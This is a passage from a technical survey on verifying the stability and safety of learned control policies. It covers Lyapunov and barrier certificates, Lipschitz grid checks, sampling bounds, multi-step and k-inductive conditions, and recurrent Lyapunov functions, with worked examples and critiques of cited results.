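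In continuous time, the condition is hard to verify mainly because it contains the product ∇V·f, and linear functions bound products poorly. The discrete-time condition contains no gradient and is easier to bound. Yarbrough and colleagues avoid part of the problem by making V a ReLU network and listing all its affine regions. On each region ∇V is constant, so only f needs bounding, and V can be checked for positivity at the region's corners. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) instead bounds higher derivatives of the network, which takes more computation per box of states but leaves fewer boxes to check.

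Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking whether a ReLU network is a valid Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so every known algorithm for this check takes exponential time in the worst case.

### Grids with a Lipschitz margin

A finite set of samples can also prove the inequality everywhere if the function cannot change much between them. Let g(x) be the quantity that must be negative, such as dV/dt, and suppose g has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L·|x − y| between any two states x and y. If every state lies within ε of some sample, and g < −L·ε at every sample, then g < 0 on the whole region. For the sine example above, L is about 200 and every state lies within 0.05 of a sample, so each sample would need a decrease of about 10. No sample has a decrease of more than 2, so the candidate correctly fails the check.

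The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. If distance is measured by the largest coordinate difference, each sample covers a cube of half-width ε, so a box of half-width R in d dimensions needs (R/ε)^d samples. With R/ε = 100, this is 10,000 samples in two dimensions, 10¹² in six and 10²⁴ in twelve. At a billion checks per second, the six-dimensional grid takes 17 minutes and the twelve-dimensional one takes 32 million years. Other norms change the constant factor but not the exponent. A smaller Lipschitz constant L allows a coarser grid, so designers often limit the slopes of V and the policy during training.

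Strong and colleagues build the margin into the fitting. They connect the sampled states into a mesh of triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and make the barrier affine on each cell. At every corner of a cell, the barrier inequality must hold with a margin of b·L·c, where b bounds the slope of the barrier, L is here the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and c is at least the cell's diameter. These are hard constraints in an optimisation problem rather than penalties in a loss, so any feasible solution is a certificate. The method uses observed transitions and needs no model, but it does need a valid value of L, and an estimate from data might be too small. They demonstrate it on systems with two state variables.

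### Why checks fail near the equilibrium

V cannot decrease at the equilibrium, because the state does not move there, and it decreases only slowly nearby. In the two-state example, dV/dt = −|x|², whose slope on the unit disc is at most 2. A grid with ε = 0.01 therefore requires a decrease of more than 0.02 at each sample, and all samples within 0.14 of the origin fail, although V is a valid Lyapunov function. Shrinking the unproved disc to a radius of 0.01 requires ε = 0.00005, which raises the number of samples from 10,000 to 400 million. Cells that shrink in proportion to their distance from the origin avoid most of this increase, but no cell that contains the origin can pass, because dV/dt is zero at the origin.

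Learned functions can also have real violations near the equilibrium. If the lowest point of V is slightly off the equilibrium, V must increase along the trajectory that starts at that point. Long and colleagues note that learned policies often settle near the target rather than exactly on it.

Most checks therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. According to Yarbrough and colleagues, its radius is about 10⁻⁶ in their own tool, between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² in two tools based on dReal, and about 0.1 after rescaling in the method of Li and colleagues. These checks prove only practical stability, and the size of the final region depends on the shape of V as well as on the neighbourhood left out. If the check on the two-state example leaves out a disc of radius 0.1, V can be as high as 0.047 on the disc's edge. A trajectory may enter the disc and leave it with V at that value, so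 the proof only shows that trajectories end up within 0.42 of the origin.

Li and colleagues leave out a sublevel set {V ≤ c1} instead. They prove the decrease for c1 ≤ V ≤ c2 and also check that no trajectory starting in {V ≤ c2} can leave through the edge of the training box. Both sublevel sets are then invariant, and every trajectory from the larger one enters the smaller one in finite time. To prove convergence to the equilibrium, the designer still needs a local argument, such as a quadratic Lyapunov function for the linearised closed loop, valid on the whole excluded set.

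### What formal checks have achieved

The table lists recent results for continuous-time systems. The times for Yarbrough and colleagues include training, while those for Li and colleagues cover only verification.

| System | State variables | What was proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six small benchmarks, Li and colleagues | 2 | Trajectories from a sublevel set enter a smaller one | 3 to 4 s each |
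| Cartpole, Li and colleagues | 4 | The same | 76,443 s (21 hours) |
| Planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues | 6 | One sublevel set is invariant | 209,504 s (58 hours) |
| Robot arm, Yarbrough and colleagues | 4 | V decreases on a box of half-width π/8, outside a tiny hole | 3,194 s |
| Epidemic model without a learned controller, Yarbrough and colleagues | 10 | V decreases on the given box, outside a tiny hole | 77 s |

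The certified cartpole region has a volume of about 306 in the units of the state, more than 330 times the previous best. For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues checked only a thin band around the level V = 0.2, which proves that trajectories stay inside but not that they converge. They also estimate a far larger region of attraction, supported only by a gradient search and simulations. They have no formal result for a quadrotor with twelve state variables, and longer gradient searches often still found violations.

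In discrete time, Long and colleagues formally verified the ordinary one-step condition for a planar quadrotor on a region of volume 103. The difficulty of verification depends on more than the number of dimensions. The certificate for the ten-variable epidemic model, which has quadratic dynamics, needed only 107 affine regions, whereas the robot arm, with trigonometric dynamics and a neural controller, needed about 3,000 in four dimensions.

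### Guarantees from random samples

When formal proof is out of reach, designers often report tests on random states. Long and colleagues checked a multi-step version of the decrease condition at a million random cartpole states and found no violation. If the violating fraction of states is p, then N independent samples all pass with probability (1 − p)^N, which falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/N. So if the designer fixed the certificate before drawing the samples, a million passes show with 95 per cent confidence that at most three in a million states drawn from the same distribution violate the condition, where the confidence level refers to the random draw of the test samples.

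Scenario bounds extend this reasoning to a certificate fitted to the same samples. If the fit is a convex problem with m free parameters, N ≥ (2/p)·(m + ln(1/β)) samples are enough to keep the violating fraction at or below p with confidence 1 − β. For 28 parameters, p = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, that is about 8,400 samples. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the designer needs fresh test samples or a different bound.

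A large fraction of trajectories can fail even when only a small fraction of states violate the condition, because many trajectories can pass through the same few states. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the violating patch covers 0.05 per cent of the interval, yet a quarter of all starting states never reach zero. Convergence makes this worse by concentrating trajectories. Suppose a closed loop halves all six state variables at each step, and starting states are uniform on a box. After three steps, every trajectory is inside a box with 1/262,144 of the original volume. A violating set that covers one millionth of the original box could lie inside this smaller box and contain 26 per cent of all trajectories at that step. For the cartpole, a box that fills three millionths of the state space is about 4 per cent as wide as the space in each of the four variables, which is large enough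 to block the way to the equilibrium.

Bounding the fraction of unsafe trajectories requires sampling trajectories. Li and colleagues simulated more than a million for the twelve-variable quadrotor, and all converged. If the starting states were independent, this suggests that at most about three in a million starting states from the same distribution fail under the same model within the simulated time, but it does not show which ones.

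Conformal prediction gives a related guarantee for a measured quantity, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle along a trajectory. If an engineer records this distance for 999 random trajectories and takes the tenth smallest, the next trajectory from the same distribution will keep at least that distance with probability 99 per cent or more. This probability is over the random draw of all 1,000 trajectories, so for one particular set of recordings the true rate may be somewhat below 99 per cent. The guarantee also does not apply to each starting state separately, and a small group of states might fail every time. It no longer holds if the distribution changes, for example because the designer retrains the policy or the vehicle moves to a new site.

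### Barrier certificates for random disturbances

A stochastic barrier certificate bounds, for each starting state, the probability that a system subject to random disturbances such as wind reaches an unsafe state within T steps. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) reviews the usual conditions. In their simplest form, a function v must be non-negative everywhere and at least 1 on unsafe states, and from every safe state x its expected value at the next step must be at most v(x) + β. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps, starting from x, is then at most v(x) + β·T.

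The proof is by induction on the number of steps. With no steps left, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is 1 on unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, so v bounds it. Suppose v + β·k bounds the probability for k steps. Then from a safe state x, the probability for k + 1 steps is at most the expected next value of v plus β·k, which is at most v(x) + β·(k + 1). The bound also holds on unsafe states because v is at least 1 there.

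For example, let x_{k+1} = 0.5·x_k + w_k, where the disturbance w_k has mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, and let |x| ≥ 1 be unsafe. With v(x) = x², the expected next value is 0.25·x² + 0.01, so β = 0.01 works. Starting from x = 0, the bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state is 10 per cent for ten steps and 100 per cent for a hundred, which is useless. A sharper formula that Chen and colleagues quote gives 63 per cent for a hundred steps. If the disturbance is Gaussian, the true probability is below 10⁻¹⁴. The bounds are so loose mostly because x² uses only the variance of the disturbance. Chen and colleagues also show that the usual conditions are stricter than necessary on unsafe states, and they obtain tighter bounds by relaxing them.

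The inequality on the expected value must still hold at every safe state, so these certificates need the same kinds of proof as deterministic ones. Chen and colleagues use sum-of-squares programming. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses dReal for the corresponding stability question. It obtains a larger region than a sum-of-squares method but describes high-dimensional systems as a significant remaining challenge.

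## Letting the function rise for a while

Most of the work in checking a standard certificate is verifying that V decreases at every state and every step. A weaker condition requires only that V be lower several steps later than it is now, so V may rise in between.

### Decrease over M steps

Let x_0, x_1, x_2, … be the successive states of a discrete-time closed loop. The M-step condition is V(x_M) < V(x_0) for every starting state x_0 other than the equilibrium. With M = 1, this is the ordinary decrease condition.

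Suppose we sample the two-state example once a second. After t seconds, the Euclidean distance from the origin can be as much as e^(−t)·(2t + √(4t² + 1)) times its initial value. This factor is 1.56 after one second, 1.10 after two and 0.60 after three, so V(x) = |x| fails the test for M = 1 and M = 2 but passes for M = 3, and the designer doesn't need to find a tilted ellipse. In general, if |φ(t, x)| ≤ C·e^(−λt)·|x|, this V passes when M seconds exceed ln(C)/λ. The loose constants found earlier, C = 4.24 and λ = 0.106, would give M = 14, though three steps are enough.

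The ellipse hasn't gone away, however. Define

W(x_0) = V(x_0) + V(x_1) + … + V(x_{M−1}).

One step later the sum has lost V(x_0) and gained V(x_M), so W(x_1) − W(x_0) = V(x_M) − V(x_0) < 0. W is an ordinary Lyapunov function. In the example, with V = |x|² and M = 3, it works out as

W(x) = 1.15·x1² + 1.38·x1·x2 + 4.49·x2²,

whose level sets are ellipses tilted the same way as those of the hand-made certificate. The shape now comes from the dynamics, so the designer does not have to guess it.

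Suppose the condition holds on a compact sublevel set S = {V ≤ c}. Since W is at least as large as V, the set {W ≤ c} lies inside S, and W falls at every state in it, so {W ≤ c} is invariant. Trajectories from the rest of S also converge, because every M-th state is back in S with a lower V, but they may leave S in between. In the example, they leave the unit disc and reach a distance of 1.57 from the origin. An M-step certificate on S therefore doesn't guarantee that trajectories starting in S satisfy a constraint at its edge, and the model must also be accurate wherever they go outside S.

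Letting V rise for a while makes the condition harder to check, because V(x_M) contains M nested copies of the closed loop, including the policy, and a verifier's bounds get looser with each copy.

In continuous time, one compares V(φ(T, x)) with V(x) for a fixed time T, and the integral of V along the trajectory from time 0 to T replaces the sum. Aeyels and Peuteman proved in 1998 that V need only fall over time intervals of bounded length, even when the dynamics change with time. Other researchers allowed dV/dt to be positive if the higher derivatives of V satisfied suitable inequalities. Ahmadi and Parrilo showed in 2011 that whenever such inequalities hold, one can write down a standard Lyapunov function made of V and its derivatives. *Can We Prove Stability by Using a Positive Definite Function* (Karafyllis, 2009) also uses a chain of derivative bounds, to show that V must reach a lower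 value within a time that depends on its present value. Siegelmann and colleagues conclude that relaxations of this kind still yield a Lyapunov function with invariant sublevel sets. These conditions therefore let one certify a system with a simpler V, but they do not make more systems certifiable.

### Weighted averages of future values

Long and colleagues use a more flexible version, the generalized Lyapunov function, which they take from work by Fürnsinn, Ebenbauer and Gharesifard on predictive control. V must again be continuous, zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. There must also be a number of steps M and non-negative weights σ_1(x), …, σ_M(x), which may depend on the state and whose average is at least 1, such that

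(1/M)·(σ_1(x)·V(x_1) + … + σ_M(x)·V(x_M)) < V(x)

at every x = x_0 other than the equilibrium. Putting all the weight on the last step gives the M-step condition.

V must drop below its present value at some step within M, because if every one of the next M values were at least V(x), their weighted average would be too. When the weights may vary with the state, such a drop is also sufficient: if V(x_i) < V(x) for some i, choosing σ_i = M and setting the other weights to zero satisfies the definition. In the sampled example, the drop still takes three steps for V = |x|, since from (0, 1) the distance is 1.52 after one step and 1.09 after two.

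Convergence follows by jumping from each state to a later one where V is lower. The jumps are at most M steps long, V goes to zero along them, and continuity takes care of the states in between. (For stability, the published proof assumes that the distance to the equilibrium also shrinks at each jump, which does not follow from V falling. Working with small sublevel sets of V instead of small balls repairs it.)

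When the weights are constants, the condition again implies a standard certificate. It is the sum of c_j·V(x_j) from j = 0 to M − 1, where c_j = (σ_{j+1} + … + σ_M)/M. Over one step, this sum changes by the weighted average minus c_0·V(x_0), which is negative because c_0 is at least 1. Long and colleagues propose a sum with coefficients 1, β, β², … for a small β, but that sum may not decrease. For example, the system that sends (x, y) to (y/4, 2x) halves the state every two steps, and V = |x| + |y| meets the two-step condition with weights 0.4 and 1.6. Their formula then requires β below 0.2. But from (1, 0) to (0, 2) their sum rises from 1 + 2β to 2 + β/2, whereas the sum with coefficients c_j, V(x_0) + 0.8·V(x_1), falls from 2.6 to 2.4.

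If the weights change with the state, a converse theorem still guarantees that a standard Lyapunov function exists, but the short formula no longer gives one.

### A scalar example with a discount factor

Long and colleagues motivate their condition with the earlier system x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k, whose optimal policy is stable only for discount factors γ above 1/3. The optimal total cost is J(x) = p·x² for some number p, and the policy multiplies the state by F = 2/(1 + γp) at each step. A one-step test from earlier work, based on a Lyapunov function equal to J plus a quadratic term, certifies stability only for γ > 0.8090.

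To see where 0.8090 comes from, write ℓ for the cost of the present step. Then J(x_0) = ℓ + γ·J(x_1), and so

J(x_1) − J(x_0) = ((1 − γ)·J(x_0) − ℓ)/γ.

The test replaces J by an upper bound, the undiscounted cost 4.236·x², and ℓ/γ by the lower bound x². J certainly falls if 4.236·(1 − γ)/γ < 1, that is, if γ > 0.8090. The added quadratic term does not lower this threshold here, but keeping the factor 1/γ on ℓ would alone lower it to 0.764.

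The gap between 0.8090 and 1/3 therefore comes from crude bounds and has little to do with requiring a decrease at every step. Since J is a multiple of x², it falls at every step whenever the policy is stable. At γ = 0.5, for instance, F is 0.72, so J drops to 52 per cent of its value in one step. One-step certificates exist for every stable case, though this test fails to certify many of them.

Long and colleagues report that the best two-step test, with weights 1.54 and 0.46, certifies γ > 0.6229, and that longer horizons bring this bound closer to 1/3. These numbers need to be recalculated before use, because the matrix inequalities for the multi-step test appear to have a sign error. With weights 0 and 2, the inequalities as printed certify the unstable policy at γ = 0.2.

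### Learned policies: sampled checks and proofs

The reinforcement learning experiments start from policies that are already trained. V combines the policy's learned value function with a trained correction, and a second network outputs the M weights at each state. Training penalises sampled states where the weighted average exceeds 0.98·V(x).

One task is to swing up a pendulum whose motor can produce only a fifth of the torque needed to hold it horizontal. The policy has to swing back and forth to gather speed, so a function that falls at every step over the whole state space is hard to find. With M = 15, the condition held at all 10,000 test states for each of three policies, trained with the learning algorithms PPO, SAC and TD-MPC. The cartpole test mentioned earlier also found no violation. For that test, Long and colleagues used M = 20 and policies from SAC and TD-MPC. They left out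 the PPO policy because it failed to stabilise the cartpole from some starting states. Training a certificate took about 40 minutes for the pendulum and four hours for the cartpole on one graphics card.

None of this is a formal proof. If the 10,000 test states were drawn independently and uniformly, about three in 10,000 states could still violate the condition even though every test passed. Training and testing also left out a ball around the target, of radius 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cartpole, so even a perfect result would prove only practical stability. The guaranteed convergence is also slow, because the condition ensures only that V drops by 2 per cent within 15 steps, and V could take up to 3,420 steps to fall to a hundredth of its value. A designer who checks the condition only by sampling could drop the weight network and test directly whether the lowest of the next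 M values of V is at most 0.98·V(x), which is easier to satisfy.

The formal proofs cover smaller controllers that Long and colleagues trained together with V, using networks of at most four layers of eight units. They fixed the weights in advance by grid search, because verifying learned weights as well was too hard for existing tools. The table gives the volume of the region that α,β-CROWN verified.

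| System | State variables | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 | Share of the box at M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 | 16% |
| Path tracking | 2 | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 | 66% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 | 4% |

The pendulum's region doubles, while the other two grow by about 10 per cent. Each entry comes from a separate training run with its own controller, and the grid search gave the multi-step runs an extra round of tuning, so the weaker condition may not account for all of the growth. Verification also took longer, since the tool had to bound several future states and their weighted sum. The proofs apply to a model that advances in steps of 0.05 seconds by Euler's method, which assumes a constant velocity during each step.

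The general theory assumes that the dynamics map the state space into itself. This is usually false for a box around the equilibrium, and assuming it would bring back the invariance requirement. The formal check avoids this assumption by requiring, at every state of the box with V(x) < ρ, both the weighted decrease and that the next M states all lie in the box. One of those states has a lower V, so the same argument applies again from there. Trajectories that start in the certified region may leave it for up to M − 1 steps but never leave the box, at least at the sampling instants. The sampled tests on the reinforcement-learning policies check only the decrease, so they still rely on the assumption.

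### k-inductive barrier certificates

Safety has a close counterpart. *k*-induction is a method for proving properties of hardware and software, in which the proof for the next state may use the last k states instead of just one. Anand and colleagues carried it over to barrier certificates in 2021. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, train neural networks to satisfy a slightly weaker form of their conditions. In the sign convention used here, a function h is a k-inductive barrier certificate for a closed loop if, for some ε ≥ 0,

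- h ≥ 0 at every starting state;
- h < −(k − 1)·ε at every unsafe state;
- h(x_1) ≥ h(x_0) − ε wherever h(x_0) ≥ −(k − 1)·ε;
- h(x_k) ≥ h(x_0) wherever h(x_0) ≥ 0.

A trajectory that starts with h ≥ 0 can lose at most ε per step, so h is at least −(k − 1)·ε after k − 1 steps. At step k it is back at or above its starting value, and the same bound applies to the next k steps. The trajectory may leave the set {h ≥ 0} but never reaches an unsafe state. The argument only requires h(x_k) ≥ 0, so one could weaken the last condition further.

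In the sampled two-state example, if the starting states fill the unit disc, the conditions hold with k = 3, h(x) = −ln(max(|x|, 0.1)) and ε = ln 1.56, because no step multiplies |x| by more than 1.56 and three steps never increase it. The certificate proves that |x| stays at or below 1.56² ≈ 2.43 at the sampling instants. The invariant ellipse around the same disc reached 4.24, and the true maximum is 1.56. With h(x) = 1 − |x|², the conditions fail for every ε, because a larger ε also enlarges the set where the one-step condition must hold, and |x|² can grow by more than ε within that set.

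The set {h ≥ 0}, together with all states that trajectories from it visit in the next k − 1 steps, is again an ordinary invariant set. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proves that a K-inductive certificate exists if and only if the system can be kept safe, and the classical certificate is the case K = 1. As with stability, using more steps allows more functions to serve as certificates, but it does not allow more systems to be certified. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) widens the choice of functions further by splitting the proof across several of them.

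Wooding and colleagues test the idea on a made-up system with two state variables, whose dynamics contain exponentials and squared sines. They reconstruct the model from a single noise-free trajectory of seven states, given a list of six candidate terms that includes all the true ones. With k = 2 and ε = 0.1, a network with four hidden units failed its first check by dReal and passed after one round of retraining. The function that passed violates the conditions for k = 1 in a tiny region near (0.639, −2), and they conclude that only the k-inductive conditions made a solution possible. That does not follow, because another function might pass with k = 1. Their k = 1 conditions are also strict, since they never let h decrease inside the safe set, whereas the usual discrete-time condition h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − η)·h(x_k) does.

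More seriously, the example violates the theory's assumption that the dynamics map the state region, a square from −2 to 2 in each variable, into itself. From the starting state (1.5, −1), x1 passes 2 at the eleventh step. dReal checked the conditions only inside the square, so the certificate covers each trajectory only until it leaves the square. Checking that successor states stay in the region, as in the quadrotor proof, would have exposed this problem.

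### Functions that fail on small sets

The conditions so far limit how long V may rise. One can also limit where. Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018), in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*, allow dV/dt to be positive on sets of small volume. Their theorem is for continuous time and covers a compact band D = {c1 ≤ V ≤ c2} around the equilibrium. It assumes that

- dV/dt < −a·V everywhere in D outside a violating set Ω, for some a > 0;
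- the highest value of dV/dt in D is below a·c1;
- the velocity f(x) is not zero anywhere in D.

Then there is a limit ε̄ such that, if each connected piece of Ω has volume at most ε < ε̄, V stays below c2 along every trajectory that starts with V slightly below c2, and ends up at most slightly above c1. In n dimensions both margins are h·ε^(1/n) + g·ε, with explicit formulas for the constants g and h.

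The proof bounds how long V can rise:

1. Where V is rising, dV/dt is well above −a·V. Since dV/dt cannot change abruptly, a whole ball of some radius r around the state belongs to Ω.
2. As the state moves, a disc of radius r at right angles to the velocity sweeps out a tube inside Ω. The tube's volume is the disc's volume times the distance travelled, provided that the trajectory does not curl back into its own tube.
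3. That volume is at most ε and the speed has a positive minimum, so the trajectory soon leaves the piece of Ω.
4. On the way in and out, dV/dt has to pass through clearly negative values. If the visit is short enough, V loses more there than it gains in the middle.

Step 3 fails if the velocity can be zero, because a trajectory could then stop inside Ω. This happens in the earlier one-dimensional loop, where trajectories come to rest at the edge of a tiny violating patch.

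Computing ε̄ requires the highest and lowest speed in D, the largest gradient of V, Lipschitz constants for f and for that gradient, a, c1 and the highest dV/dt. Liu and colleagues work through a planar spiral with V = |x|² on the ring between radius 0.7 and 1. Inside a disc of radius 0.01 centred at (0.8, 0), the inward pull weakens and briefly becomes a slight outward push. The speed is at least 1.4, the Lipschitz constant of f is about 91, and V never rises faster than 0.0128. The limit is 3.86 × 10⁻⁴ and the violating disc has an area of 3.14 × 10⁻⁴, so the theorem applies and trajectories end up within about 0.71 of the origin. Liu and colleagues call the limit rather conservative. It allows a violating disc only slightly larger than theirs, which covers about 0.02 per cent of the ring.

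A small violating fraction of states normally gives no bound on the fraction of bad trajectories, but with the theorem it does. If an engineer using the spiral's constants draws about 12,400 independent states uniformly from the ring and finds dV/dt < −a·V at all of them, then with 95 per cent confidence the violating set's volume is below the theorem's limit. In that case, every trajectory from inside the ring behaves as the theorem describes. The constants must be true bounds, though, and the number of samples needed grows quickly with the dimension n, because the limit scales with the volume of a small disc of dimension n − 1. With the same constants in six dimensions, the limit would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, the volume of a ball of radius 0.004, and the engineer would need some 7 × 10¹⁴ samples.

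The theorem does not prove convergence to the equilibrium itself because the velocity is zero there. Liu and colleagues also give a global version that applies the argument to one band after another. It proves convergence to the equilibrium, but only if the violating pieces shrink fast enough towards it.

Chang and Gao (2021) apply the idea to model-free reinforcement learning in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*. They train a critic network V alongside the policy, using a loss that penalises negative values of V and positive values of dV/dt. They estimate dV/dt as (V(s′) − V(s))/Δt from consecutive states s and s′. The policy update, a variant of PPO, then penalises actions that make V rise. To check the trained critic, they cover the state space with cells, estimate dV/dt at the centre of each, and mark the cells that violate the decrease condition.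 Gao therefore describes the certification as sampling-based in *Correct-by-Learning Methods for Reliable Control*.

Their restatement of the theorem is false because it leaves out the condition that the velocity must not vanish. The omission matters in practice because a learned policy can easily create an unwanted equilibrium, where V cannot decrease. Someone who receives such a certificate should ask for the constants that determine ε̄ and a separate search for states in the band with f(x) = 0. Without a model, an engineer can only estimate the minimum speed and the Lipschitz constants from data, and an estimate that is slightly too favourable invalidates the volume limit.

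## Proving stability from trajectories that return

The M-step conditions let V rise for a while, but they compare its values at fixed times. Another approach gives each starting state its own return time and relaxes set invariance directly, so trajectories may leave a set as long as they keep coming back. Shen and colleagues proposed this approach to estimate regions of attraction from sampled trajectories, and Siegelmann and colleagues built a theory of stability on it. Both groups consider a closed loop with a fixed policy.

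### Recurrent sets and the time limit

A set S is recurrent if, for every x in S and every t ≥ 0, there is a later time t′ > t with φ(t′, x) in S. It is τ-recurrent if t′ can always be chosen at most τ after t. An invariant set is τ-recurrent for every τ > 0. (Maghenem and Ghanbarpour use "recurrent" for a different property, that trajectories from everywhere reach the interior of the set.)

The unit disc in the two-state example is τ-recurrent but not invariant. After t seconds, the distance from the origin is at most

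exp(arsinh(2t) − t)

times its initial value, and for each t some starting state reaches this factor. (It is the growth factor from the M-step example, written differently.) The exponent has the derivative 2/√(1 + 4t²) − 1, which is zero at t = √3/2 ≈ 0.87, where the factor peaks at 1.57. The factor is back to 1 when sinh t = 2t, at t ≈ 2.18. At that moment every trajectory that started in the disc is in the disc, so τ = 2.18 works. The trajectory from the edge of the disc at 75 degrees goes furthest and also stays away longest, for 2.16 seconds. Because the system is linear, the same τ works for a disc of any radius.

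The time limit τ makes the property testable, because a simulation of length τ shows whether a trajectory returns in time. Shen and colleagues point out that with plain recurrence, one does not know in advance how long a trajectory may take to return. A simulated trajectory that is still outside after an hour may still return later.

A compact set can be recurrent without being τ-recurrent for any τ. Suppose the state circles the origin at an angular speed equal to its distance r from the origin, and let S be the segment from the origin to (1, 0). A state in S at distance r > 0 returns to S every 2π/r seconds, and the origin never moves, so S is recurrent. But the return times grow without limit near the origin, so no single τ bounds them all.

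Shen and colleagues prove that this cannot happen to a compact set inside the region of attraction if the equilibrium lies in the set's interior, so such a set is τ-recurrent for some finite τ. They take a Lyapunov function V, find its lowest and highest values on the boundary of the set, and divide the difference by the slowest rate at which V falls between those two levels. The resulting τ can be far longer than necessary. For the unit disc and the hand-made V, the two levels are 0.264 and 4.736, and V can fall as slowly as 0.056 per second between them, so the calculation gives 80 seconds instead of 2.18.

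Recurrence alone does not prove convergence. A disc that contains a closed orbit can be invariant, and therefore recurrent, while trajectories circle in it forever. Shen and colleagues therefore assume that the equilibrium is already known to be asymptotically stable, and that the compact set around it contains no other state that a trajectory approaches again and again. Under these assumptions, the set is recurrent if and only if it lies in the region of attraction. Siegelmann and colleagues avoid these assumptions by adding a function V.

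### One return is enough

The definition of τ-recurrence involves infinitely many returns, but for a compact set one needs to check only the first. If the trajectory from every x in S is in S at some time in (0, τ], then S is τ-recurrent. Siegelmann and colleagues prove this as follows:

1. Starting from x, let t1 be the last time in (0, τ] at which the trajectory is in S. A last time exists because S is closed. Repeat this from the state at t1 to get t2, and so on.
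2. Successive return times are at most τ apart. If they grow without limit, the next return after any given time comes within τ, so S is τ-recurrent.
3. Suppose instead that the return times pile up at some finite time t*. The trajectory cannot escape to infinity before t*, because it would then have to leave the compact set S for good. The state at t* is thus a limit of states in S and belongs to S.
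4. For large n, t* is less than τ after t_n and later than t_{n+1}. But t_{n+1} was supposed to be the last time in S within τ of t_n, which is a contradiction.

The result also shows that trajectories from S exist for all time, so one does not have to assume it.

The one-return test requires the set to be closed. For example, under dx/dt = −1, a trajectory starting at any x in the interval 0 < x ≤ 1 is at x/2 after x/2 seconds. That point is still in the interval, so the test passes with τ = 0.5. But every trajectory leaves the interval at zero within one second and never returns.

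### How far a trajectory can go before it returns

A limit on the time away also limits the distance, provided that the dynamics cannot carry the state off too fast. The bound uses two constants. F is the highest speed |f(x)| on S, where f is the closed-loop velocity. L is the one-sided Lipschitz constant, the smallest number such that

(f(y) − f(x))·(y − x) ≤ L·|y − x|²

for all x and y in the set of states that trajectories from S visit within τ, together with its edge. L limits how fast two trajectories can separate, and it is negative if all of them approach each other. For smooth dynamics on a convex region, L is the highest value that the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of the Jacobian takes there. (Siegelmann and colleagues also cover norms other than the Euclidean one, with a generalised inner product.)

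Let u(t) = |φ(t, x) − x| be the distance from the starting state. Its derivative satisfies

u·du/dt = (f(φ) − f(x))·(φ − x) + f(x)·(φ − x) ≤ L·u² + F·u.

Dividing by u gives du/dt ≤ L·u + F, and since u starts at zero, the distance from S at any time up to τ is at most

F·(e^(Lτ) − 1)/L,

or F·τ if L = 0. If S is τ-recurrent, the argument starts afresh at each return, so the bound holds for all time.

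In the two-state example, the top speed on the unit disc is F = 2 + √5 ≈ 4.24. The symmetric part of the system matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −3, so L = 1. With τ = 2.18, the bound is about 33, but no trajectory gets more than 0.57 outside the disc. Using the ordinary Lipschitz constant, 4.24, for L would also be valid, but would give a bound of about 10,000.

The bound is loose because it allows the trajectory to move outwards for the whole of τ, even though it must return by then. For a disc around an equilibrium, the same kind of constants can give a tighter bound. Comparing the trajectory with the equilibrium instead of its starting state shows that its distance from the origin grows at a rate of at most 1, which reduces the bound from 33 to 7.8. The distance also shrinks at a rate of at most 3, so a trajectory that is back in the disc by 2.18 seconds must turn round early enough to get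 there. Using both rates reduces the bound to 4.1. For a strongly nonlinear system, the exponential can make the bound useless. In Siegelmann and colleagues' test with three coupled oscillators, L ≈ 13.3 and τ = 1.25, so e^(Lτ) is about 17 million.

The constants also depend on the norm. If we measure distance by √V, using the hand-made V, L is about −0.106. A norm with negative L shrinks along every trajectory, so it is already an ordinary Lyapunov function and its balls are invariant. Recurrence is useful to a designer who has not found such a norm.

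L has to hold everywhere the trajectories go within τ, and this region is not known beforehand. In practice, one guesses a box that encloses the region, computes L on the box, and verifies that no trajectory leaves it within τ.

### Recurrent Lyapunov functions

Let S be a compact set with the equilibrium in its interior, and let V be continuous, zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. Siegelmann and colleagues define three conditions, each with a fixed τ > 0:

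- V is a recurrent Lyapunov function (RLF) over S if, for every x in S, there is a time s in (0, τ] with φ(s, x) in S and V(φ(s, x)) ≤ V(x).
- V is a strict RLF if V(φ(s, x)) < V(x) for every x other than the equilibrium.
- V is an exponential RLF with rate α > 0 if e^(αs)·V(φ(s, x)) ≤ V(x), and if V also lies between two positive multiples of |x|.

The time s may differ from state to state, and V need not be differentiable. The trajectory must be in S at the moment V satisfies its inequality. Otherwise, V might be low at a state outside S, where nothing guarantees another return. If V satisfies the first condition, S is τ-recurrent, and so is every set {x in S : V(x) ≤ c}.

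For the two-state example, V(x) = |x| is an RLF over the unit disc with τ = 2.18, and any larger τ makes it strict.

### Where invariance comes back

Siegelmann and colleagues first prove that an equilibrium with an RLF is stable. The classical proof uses small invariant sublevel sets around the equilibrium. These may not exist for an RLF, but small recurrent sets do, and adding the states that trajectories visit between returns makes a recurrent set invariant.

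To see this, let S be compact and τ-recurrent, and let the tube of S be the set of all states that trajectories from S reach within τ. At any time, a trajectory from S is at most τ past its most recent chosen return, so its state is in the tube. The tube is therefore the set of all states that these trajectories visit, which is invariant, as shown earlier.

Given ε > 0, small enough that the ball of radius ε lies in S, the stability proof finds such a tube inside this ball:

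1. Choose a smaller radius r such that r plus the containment bound for the ball of radius r is at most ε. This is possible because the velocity is zero at the equilibrium, so the top speed F shrinks to zero with the ball.
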